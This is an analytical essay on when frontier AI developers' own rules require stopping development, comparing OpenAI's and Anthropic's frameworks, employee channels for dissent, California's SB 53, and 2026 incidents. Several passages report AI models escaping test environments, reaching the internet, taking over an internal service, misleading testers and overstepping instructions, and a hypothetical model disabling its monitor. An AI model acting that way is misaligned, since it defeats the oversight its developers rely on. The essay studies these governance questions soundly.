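Governance, which includes decision-making, challenge from advisers, audit and oversight by the board, has the largest gap. A company could close much of it by adopting its competitors' practices. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can also adapt governance practices from older industries, but may still need to invent methods for analysing AI risk.

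They found that most companies' frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. It was also unclear who had the final decision or a veto. An employee who invoked such a framework to stop a training run would have trouble showing that anyone was obliged to act.

These scores, like the earlier ones, rate documents, so a company that ignored a clear procedure would score as well as one that followed it. The study also predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's 30-minute rule. Even a perfect score for clarity wouldn't mean that the right person decides. OpenAI's framework is clear that the chief executive can overrule the SAG, which a reader may find worrying.

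California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework. The fines should encourage companies to keep their promises, but they also give company lawyers a reason to write that the company "may consider" stopping rather than that it "will stop".

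## When do the companies' own rules require a stop?

OpenAI's rules require the company to halt development of a model in some circumstances. Anthropic's rules did too from 2023 until February 2026, when the company replaced a general promise to pause with narrower promises that depend on what its competitors do.

### High and Critical at OpenAI

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI applies two levels, High and Critical, to three kinds of capability. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new route to severe harm, with no ready precedent.

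| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Hacking | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful security holes | Finds and exploits unknown security holes in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
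| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months running |

The High rules mainly concern release, but some apply earlier. OpenAI must secure any High model against theft while building it. If the model is High in hacking, OpenAI also needs protections against misalignment before employees use it on a large scale, because such a model might be able to get past the company's sandboxes and monitors.

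At the Critical level, OpenAI's instruction is to "halt further development" until it has specified protections that would meet a Critical standard. The order is unusually plain, but it appears in a column headed "guidelines" and lasts only until OpenAI has specified the protections, which could mean just writing them down. A separate rule partly closes this gap by requiring protections that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so OpenAI couldn't resume work under a standard it had written but not met. That rule doesn't define "sufficiently" with a number, so the company's leaders have to judge what is enough.

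In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it doesn't appear to have done so. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model, for hacking, in *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the April 2025 framework. The announcement includes a section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require. That may count as specifying the missing standard, though a post about one model is easier to set aside than a rule for all of them.

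The framework also has a gap for bad behaviour, because its thresholds measure what a model can do. Suppose M, the imaginary model from earlier sections, is already High in hacking and breaks out of its sandbox, but tests show it is no better at hacking than before. The framework requires OpenAI to review its protections if it has reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected, but it doesn't require a stop. The 30-minute rule of August 2026 covers this case, but OpenAI introduced it in a blog post and has not yet added it to the framework.

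### If a rival has weaker protections

OpenAI can lower its requirements if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

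Suppose a careless rival releases a Critical hacking model, and the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack within a year rises to 5%. If OpenAI then released M, the chance would be 5.1% with full protections or 5.4% with lighter ones. Someone at OpenAI would have to decide whether the extra 0.3 percentage points are a meaningful increase, and the framework sets no numerical threshold.

The duty to keep stronger protections than the rival stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but OpenAI's protections could still weaken as the rival's do. If protections could be scored out of ten, OpenAI might drop from eight to five because a rival is at four, then to three when the rival drops to two. The requirement about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but each drop might look small on its own.

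Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. Whenever the SAG assesses whether protections are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' released models already create. None of the clause's conditions, such as a public announcement, apply to that assessment.

### Safety cases before further training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety documentation, and ideally a safety case, before any frontier RL run continues. Under the 2025 framework, training can usually go on unless evidence shows that the model has crossed a threshold or is likely to. If a safety case were required, training would stop unless OpenAI could show why it was safe to continue. That rule would be much stricter, provided a weak safety case could be rejected.

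The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of what OpenAI thinks a safety case should cover. Developers should clean up training data, penalise attempts to cheat and keep records that a model can't alter. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels that would block further progress. If a monitor detects serious misbehaviour, it should alert someone on call and automatically pause the training run. These guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they would not cover a finished model that employees are already using.

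OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. Engineers who certify an aircraft have records of how earlier aircraft failed, but an AI developer has much less evidence to use because its next model may have abilities that none of its earlier models had.

OpenAI seems not to have published either the revised Preparedness Framework it promised in August or its planned framework for safety cases by the start of December. By 18 November it was describing safety cases as a process it had already introduced, but outsiders don't know what a safety case has to show, or whether OpenAI has ever rejected one.

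Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies across the industry show they have adequate protections each time their models are about to pass an agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The test for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

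OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Many recent improvements have come from such reasoning, so a model could become much more dangerous without getting any closer to a limit based on perplexity alone.

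### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. A year later, it described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, with higher levels for more dangerous capabilities. According to GovAI's independent analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The promise didn't depend on other companies doing the same, but it had exceptions. The 2023 policy allowed looser limits in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless developer. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another frontier developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections.

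The next few versions kept this promise but changed some of what could trigger it. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that a model able to survive and copy itself without human help would prompt further tests, rather than automatically triggering stronger protections as before. It also extended the time allowed between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to test more often but less well. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one. Anthropic had sensible reasons for these changes, but they also gave it more discretion over when the promise applied.

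By early 2026 some thresholds were becoming hard to judge. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that it was increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its rules, which ended the general promise to pause. The timing is weak evidence that Anthropic changed the rules to avoid being bound by them, because it had already volunteered to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, which covered much of what crossing that threshold would have required.

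Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly for a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that not even a powerful state could steal it and cause a catastrophe. Its own plan, which it could carry out in full without meeting that recommendation, is to complete ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test its models for misalignment and publish the results.

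### Which competitor scenarios require a delay?

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy contains what remains of the duty to stop. The company's commitments there depend on its competitors, and in two of the three scenarios it must delay both development and deployment.

| Scenario | When it applies | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Yes, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
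| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Yes, until it reduces risk at least as much as they do |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Not necessarily, but it must make a significant effort to match the protection |

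"Highly capable" applies here only if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes training three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

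OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes progress at five times the 2024 pace. The baselines differ, but Anthropic's threshold would probably be reached first. Once OpenAI reaches its own threshold, it must halt until it has specified adequate protections, whereas Anthropic has to delay only if one of the scenarios in the table applies.

Neither of the scenarios that require a delay covers a close race with a careless competitor. In such a race, Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead and its competitors don't all have strong protections, so it can carry on. A stop may matter most in this situation. Anthropic also has no duty to delay if it can't tell how far ahead it is, because it then lacks clear evidence of a lead. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies.

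In April 2026, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, which the company said had also been true under version 3.0. It added that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where the scenarios didn't require it, and kept this wording in version 3.4, from July. The policy therefore doesn't discourage pausing in these cases, but it doesn't require it either. Anthropic used this freedom in November. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, which Dario Amodei called a proactive step.

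### Was Anthropic right to withdraw the promise?

Anthropic defends the change with a collective-action argument. The total risk depends on every developer, so a company that pauses alone may not reduce it much. If the others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace. The company that paused can also no longer do safety research at the frontier or influence what happens there. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

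In the formula from the section on judging risk, e is the share of the risk that a stop removes. Anthropic is arguing that e is small when rivals continue, and could be negative. Suppose M adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, and a six-month pause to improve its protections would halve that. If the pause also lets a careless rival take the lead, and that adds 0.2 points, pausing still lowers the total risk by 0.3 points. If the rival's lead adds 0.8 points, pausing raises the total by 0.3 points. The argument depends on the size of these two effects, and Anthropic's policy estimates neither.

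Critics say Anthropic withdrew a promise, and on the wording they are clearly right. The company used to commit not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections. It now writes that it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Whether it had a good enough reason is harder to judge. A promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would hurt the company, and competition is one of the main reasons it would. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so it should have foreseen that it might have to pause alone.

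The best reply is that a promise the company would probably break under pressure falsely reassures the public. Anthropic's policy now restrains the company less but requires it to disclose more. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses significant risks, even if other companies' models make its own contribution relatively small, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify those risks.

Anthropic could have kept more of the restraint, for example by promising to pause for up to three months whatever its rivals did and making only a longer pause depend on them. The collective-action argument is much weaker against a short pause, which gives rivals less time to get ahead. In October, Anthropic announced plans for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It isn't clear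 whether the framework would bind Anthropic or only recommend rules for governments.

### Stop clauses at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

As more companies have written frameworks, the share that set conditions for halting development has fallen. In an early comparison of three companies' policies, METR found that all three set conditions for halting both development and deployment if protections were insufficient. By December 2025, four of the twelve frameworks it compared had no such condition for development.

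Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required an approved safety case before general release. A rule that covers only release would still let a company keep training a dangerous model and use it internally. Meta left approval to a leadership team, and xAI had no clear procedure for responding when a model crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind and Meta have since revised their frameworks.

### One model under different rules

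Suppose M is partway through RL. In tests with good tools but no human help, it finds and exploits previously unknown security holes in six of ten well-defended systems. The testers can't agree whether six systems in a laboratory count as "many hardened real-world critical systems", as OpenAI's Critical threshold requires. M clearly meets at least the High threshold. The company has good protections for a High model but nothing stronger, and it believes a rival will have a similar model in three months.

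| Question | OpenAI's 2025 framework | Anthropic's policy, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Can training continue? | Yes, with extra protections if OpenAI forecasts that M will be Critical. No, if M is Critical and OpenAI has not specified protections for that level | Yes, unless the chief executive and the RSO decide otherwise |
| Can employees use M widely? | Only with protections against misalignment | Yes, but Anthropic may have to publish an analysis of the new risks |
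| Can customers use M? | Only once the protections sufficiently reduce the risk | Yes, if the RSO approves |
| Does the rival matter? | Not until it has built or released such a model with weaker protections | Not for a required delay, unless M can also automate AI research |

If M were OpenAI's model, the most important decision would be whether to classify it as Critical. The SAG could order a deep dive to find out. If that took six weeks, the framework would not clearly require OpenAI to halt training in the meantime, and it would require extra protections only if OpenAI forecast that M would turn out to be Critical. A cautious company would make that forecast from these test results, but a company in a hurry could wait for the deep dive. In August 2026 OpenAI was cautious with Astra and paused some of its work before reaching a final decision.

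If M were Anthropic's, its hacking ability alone would not require any delay, and an employee who wanted to stop its training could not cite a clause that required it. The thresholds in version 3.1 of the policy cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks by customers. Version 3.4 appears similar, since its rules for reporting on new models list chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research. M's skills could still count as evidence that it might sabotage Anthropic from inside, which the company would have to assess. Anthropic also has protections against hacking outside this policy, so M would have some safeguards when it reached customers.

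Now suppose that M could also automate AI research. If three months counts as "soon", Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead and has no duty to delay on that ground. Otherwise, it must delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained or no longer thinks its lead is significant, even if M is just as dangerous by then. Without a clear lead, Anthropic would still have to delay if it reduced risk less than its competitors did and had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. If it instead relied heavily on the rival's model to justify going ahead, the board and the LTBT would both have to approve.

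## What happens when staff or directors disagree with a decision?

An employee who thinks a decision is dangerous can usually get an answer and sometimes an investigation, but a delay is much harder to get. Neither Anthropic's scaling policy nor OpenAI's policy on raising concerns requires the company to delay a launch or pause a training run while it looks into a complaint.

### From an objection to a formal report

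Suppose a tester finds that M, the imaginary model from earlier sections, sometimes switches off the program monitoring it, and M's launch is nine days away. She first tells the people training M. If they agree that this is serious, they may fix the fault or ask for more time, and the dispute ends there. If they don't, her manager can argue for more tests, but probably can't postpone the launch.

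Next, she can take the finding to the people who decide. At OpenAI, she can ask for it to be included in the report that the SAG reads, and the SAG can then order a deep dive. At Anthropic, she can comment on a draft Risk Report, and her comment goes to the chief executive and the RSO. Anthropic also promises to share the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Many colleagues can therefore check whether the report addressed her finding. But Risk Reports come out only a few times a year, so this may not help her before a launch next week.

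So far she has asked her colleagues to reconsider. If she thinks someone has broken the company's rules, or that nobody is listening, she can make a formal report.

### Anthropic's noncompliance policy

Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy openly or anonymously. They can choose who receives the report from options that include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Without this choice, a complaint that a release broke the policy could go straight to the RSO, who approves releases. If the complaint is about the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

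Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, document what it finds, take proportionate corrective action if the report is justified, and protect the person who made it from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, upheld or not. If Anthropic upholds a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

Suppose the tester reports on 2 January that Anthropic skipped a required step, and M is due for release on 9 January. She is entitled to an investigation. The company decides whether to delay the release as a corrective action, and it could release M before the investigation ends. The board might first hear of her report in late March. It would hear sooner only if the company had already agreed that she was right and that the risk was material.

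The scaling policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, who shares the final decision with the RSO. An executive outside the RSO's reporting line may still work for the chief executive. The quarterly updates make it harder to hide such a complaint, but they don't guarantee that the person complaining can reach a director.

The larger limit is the narrow definition of a breach. The noncompliance policy covers only breaches of the scaling policy, as AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, pointed out in its analysis. Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published at the time. Since February 2026, the scaling policy has contained few firm duties to stop. If the chief executive and the RSO read the tester's evidence, followed every step and released M anyway, she would strongly disagree with them but have no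 breach to report.

She would have other options inside the company. Anthropic has a general forum for safety concerns and an emergency alert system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services, according to its page on voluntary commitments. In early 2026, it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might breach the scaling policy, according to its record of changes. This could help someone who is unsure of the rules and reluctant to accuse a colleague.

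### OpenAI's channels

OpenAI lets staff raise a much wider range of safety concerns but promises less in response. In its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) accepts any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include weak protections, gaps in the launch process and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI prefers staff to discuss these concerns during ordinary work, because judging them takes a lot of technical background. Staff can also go to the Compliance team at any time, or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service that Compliance manages.

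Compliance then consults experts on the subject to find out whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. If so, they can conclude that it is a business or policy decision and leave it alone. Otherwise, they can take the matter to senior leaders, the SAG or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation".

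OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently. Staff who report a possible breach of the law or company policy should hear within two business days that the company has received the report, and normally get an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents and interviews people. Intentional breaches of AI safety policies count as misconduct, so the tester should get an investigation if she reports that a manager deliberately skipped a required test. If she reports only that M is unsafe, she gets a review of how the decision was made.

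| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Possible breaches of the scaling policy | Any good-faith safety concern, or misconduct |
| Who receives safety reports | The RSO or another executive; a director too if the report is about the RSO | The Compliance team |
| What the company promises | An investigation, and corrective action if it upholds the report | A review of how the decision was made; an investigation only for misconduct |
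| When the board hears, under company policy | Every quarter, and promptly if an upheld report involves a material risk | If Compliance and its experts escalate the concern |

AIWI criticised the 2024 version of OpenAI's policy on raising concerns and sent its findings to the company's leaders. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the revised version the most comprehensive among frontier developers, though AIWI had few others to compare it with. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which collects companies' survey answers, Anthropic and xAI said they had whistleblowing policies but kept them private, and Z.ai preferred not to answer.

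OpenAI had been far less open two years earlier. In spring 2024, the press revealed that its contracts had routinely included non-disparagement clauses, which barred people from criticising the company for life. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter asking frontier developers to stop enforcing such clauses. According to TechRepublic, they also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company, regulators or independent organisations. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024 that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff for talking to federal regulators.

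OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns after the revelations about the clauses, according to AIWI. The policy now states that staff may report to an outside authority without telling the company first. This is one of the clearest cases of public dissent changing what a frontier developer does, although it changed the rules about speaking up rather than any model.

Both companies still limit what people can disclose, although Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage anyone from raising safety concerns about it in public. OpenAI (2026) continues to forbid current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. It can be hard to explain why a model is dangerous without describing how it works. Outsiders would need to know what the three dismissed OpenAI safety researchers disclosed, and to whom,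 to judge whether the dispute was about secrecy, dissent or both.

### What California's SB 53 adds

An employee who gives up on the company's own channels can go to the government. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains two ways that SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, makes this safer.

The first protection covers all employees who report a breach of the law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, report serious incidents and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An OpenAI engineer who had good reason to believe that the company was breaking its Preparedness Framework could therefore report this to the state as a breach of the law, although employees have less to report when a framework is vaguely worded.

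The second protection applies even if nobody has broken a law, but it covers only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The report can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report.

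Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must send the person who made the report monthly updates, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute. Tech Policy Press noted that they must also share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director accused in the report. OpenAI's directors should therefore hear of concerns reported this way even if Compliance would have chosen not to escalate them.

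The law defines a catastrophic risk narrowly. It must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
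- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

An employee who feared another attack like the one on Hugging Face would need good reason to think the next one could do damage on this scale. This second protection might not cover an employee who feared that a criminal would direct a model to attack a power grid, however many people could die, because a human would be in charge of the attack.

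SB 53 is also unclear about which employees it covers. A broad reading might include anyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can lead to a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only part of the safety team, which would leave out a pretraining researcher who noticed something alarming. Contractors, who often do red-teaming, have no protection under the law. Legislators removed them from the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

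An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and a court can order the company to stop. If the employee wins, the court can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees, according to the California Legislature's summary of the law. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of $500 million, the minimum yearly revenue at which the rules on large developers apply. A lawsuit is therefore a much stronger deterrent, but the employee has to be willing to bring it.

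Even a well-founded report may not stop the company. The Institute for Law & AI found that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company hasn't broken a law. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change what they are doing. SB 53 also doesn't protect posting on social media, which is how the best-known objector of 2026 raised his concerns.

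### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before either company released them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that small tests of Bing had included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

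According to Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's directors found out about the test by chance, when an employee asked one of them about it in the office after a long board meeting. Altman had not mentioned it at the meeting, and no formal channel had brought it to their attention. The test had already happened, so the employee's question came too late to stop it. But the directors learned from the question that a safety procedure had failed and that they could not count on management to tell them.

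### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Helen Toner, one of the four, publicly accused him of "withholding information" and misrepresenting what was happening at the company. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan later quoted that accusation in a letter to Altman about the episode.

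The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they couldn't make his removal last. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. He was back within five days. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

The staff's revolt is the most successful act of dissent in OpenAI's history, and it reversed a decision by the board, which was meant to oversee the chief executive. The staff may have trusted Altman more than the directors, who gave them little explanation. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a high valuation, and the company's collapse would have ended the sale.

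The evidence is mixed on whether the crisis was a fight between safety and commerce, as people often describe it. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, a law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded that the old board had not dismissed Altman over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report. Trust and safety are also hard to separate, because a board can't judge whether a model is safe if the chief executive keeps information from it.

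The directors didn't order a halt to any model, so the case doesn't show whether a board could enforce one. But it suggests that directors need the support of staff, investors or partners to sustain a drastic decision. A board that only wanted to delay one launch might meet less resistance.

### The shortened tests of GPT-4o

OpenAI staff had nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch in spring 2024, and some later complained to reporters about the pressure. Employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

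The staff complaints about the schedule did not delay GPT-4o's launch, which went ahead on 13 May. It is less clear whether they should have. The Wall Street Journal reported that a further analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment rated its persuasion risk as medium, which was low enough for release. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o caused a catastrophe of the kind the tests were looking for. But a short test is weak evidence even when its result turns out to be right, so staff who had objected to the schedule could reasonably have made the same objection afterwards.

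Jan Leike's resignation that same week brought no known change to the launch either.

### The letter and the resignation of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Some of the company's senior leaders signed it too, so it was not a protest by staff against their managers. Its main request was for more coordination on the speed of AI development, which Anthropic could not provide alone.

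Coxon's protest, against both Anthropic and OpenAI, was much sharper. He announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September, and Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views by 10 September. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before he would have owned any of his Anthropic shares outright. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

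That answers the common suspicion that people at AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. It doesn't show that he was right about the danger or about how his colleagues make decisions. Hubinger, who worked at the same company and had similar fears, chose to stay.

Coxon objected to the AI race as a whole, so the formal channels were of little use to him. He didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking its scaling policy, and the company could have followed that policy fully while doing what he opposed.

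Days after the post, Amodei called on the industry to slow down and promised to bring in embedded evaluators. Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so safety and security measures could keep up, according to Scripps News.

The letter and Coxon's post came before these decisions and may have contributed to them, but no public evidence shows what Anthropic would have done if he had stayed or left quietly. So many people saw the post that it must have put some pressure on the company. But Anthropic had also discovered by then that its own models had attacked real organisations, which would have been reason enough to slow down, and some of its leaders had signed a letter about pace before Coxon resigned. His post most likely affected the timing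 of the decisions and how openly executives discussed the danger.

### Why public cases give a skewed picture

None of these disputes is known to have stopped a model, but that doesn't show that objecting is useless, because the public hears about only a small and unusual share of disagreements. Suppose staff raise 100 serious objections in a year. In 60 cases, managers agree and change the decision. In another 35, managers refuse and the objector accepts it or keeps quiet. In the last five, managers refuse and the objector goes to the press. An outsider would see five failed objections, though 60 of the 100 succeeded.

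An outsider can also underestimate how often objections fail. If managers had accepted only five of the 100 objections and 90 people had kept quiet, the outsider would see the same five failures. We therefore can't learn from public cases how often objections succeed inside a company. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, from 2024, described a pattern in which a company gives a safety team too few resources, employees speak out, and the company then eliminates the team in a reorganisation. OpenAI's history partly supports this, but journalists mostly meet the employees for whom the ordinary channels failed.

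People who leave can speak more freely than people who stay. A company may be unable to respond in detail without revealing secrets or discussing an employee's record, but it can also use confidentiality as an excuse. Reporters then have to guess at motives. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* cited reports that Mrinank Sharma left partly because of changes to Anthropic's safety policy. He resigned before the new policy came out, although he could have seen a draft.

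AIWI has claimed that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's reporting policy. If so, a low number of reports could mean either that a company has few problems or that its employees don't use the reporting channel. Anthropic's board sees the number of noncompliance reports each quarter, but the scaling policy doesn't require the company to publish that number.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the most informative figure would be the number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them, before any stop was necessary. A company could publish that number without naming the people involved or revealing anything about its models. It would need an agreed definition of a challenge, or managers could inflate it by counting trivial changes. Outsiders would learn more about ordinary disagreements from even a rough count than from resignation letters.

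## What has OpenAI stopped, and how were those decisions made?

Before 2026, the only things OpenAI was known to have held back for safety reasons were releases, which it delayed. In 2026, OpenAI also stopped tests, training runs and its own employees' use of models, usually after a model had done something nobody at the company intended.

### Holds before 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with several plausible paragraphs. The company published only a small version at first because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions over the next nine months, ending with the full model in November, and reported no strong evidence of misuse. Outsiders had time to study the smaller versions, and OpenAI continued its research.

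OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began selling it in March 2023. During those seven months, staff and outside experts attacked the model to find its faults, and OpenAI trained it to refuse more harmful requests. This was as much normal launch preparation as a hold on release. Some people got the model early through the Bing tests in India, which the joint safety board had not reviewed.

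In July 2025, OpenAI delayed a model whose weights it planned to publish. Altman announced that the company needed to run more safety tests and didn't know how long they would take, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. He noted that weights can't be taken back once they are out. Staff trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The SAG reviewed the results and concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold, OpenAI reported. The company published the weights that August. We know which body reviewed the evidence for this delay, but we don't know that for most of the stops that followed.

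### The stops of 2026

| When | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By July | A model built for long tasks tried to get around its limits | Employees' access to it | Work on the model itself | New tests and safeguards; length unknown |
| 5–7 July | AI agents had taken over an internal software service | Cybersecurity tests | Unclear | Repairs, after about two days |
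| From 19 July | The Hugging Face incident | Model use in research clusters that involved running code or tools able to reach the internet | Customer products | Job by job, under new controls |
| Two weeks, ending by 18 August | The same incident, and possibly wider misalignment | RL on the latest models meant for deployment | Other research and products | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
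| Until 28 August; start unknown | The same concerns | The largest planned RL run | Smaller runs and tests | New safety and security requirements |
| From 7 August | Possible Critical hacking ability in Astra | Astra work that did not meet new security rules | Astra work that did | Job by job; release began on 3 September |
| 20 September to 1 October | A model in training reached the internet | Training, tests and other tool use with the most capable models | Security testing with AI agents | Repairs, and a ban on internet access in training |
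| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra misled testers and overstepped its instructions | Its planned October release | Work on the underlying model | Release cancelled |

OpenAI hasn't publicly named the person who made any of these decisions. Altman, Pachocki and Jain have explained some of them, but may not have made the decisions they explained.

The earliest case concerns what OpenAI called a long-horizon model, which it had trained to work alone for long periods without giving up. When the model hit the limits of its test environment, it sometimes tried to get out, in one case during a harmless exercise in training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI was monitoring the model's use by a limited group of employees, so it noticed the problem and paused access. It built new tests from what it had seen and strengthened the model and its safeguards. It then restored access under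 continued monitoring, according to a passage from OpenAI quoted by thezvi.

Judging by OpenAI's account, this was the most orderly stop of the year. A small, monitored rollout inside the company exposed a fault that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI used what it learned before continuing. The account is hard to check because it gives no dates and doesn't describe how well the repaired model behaved.

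### The warning signs before the Hugging Face incident

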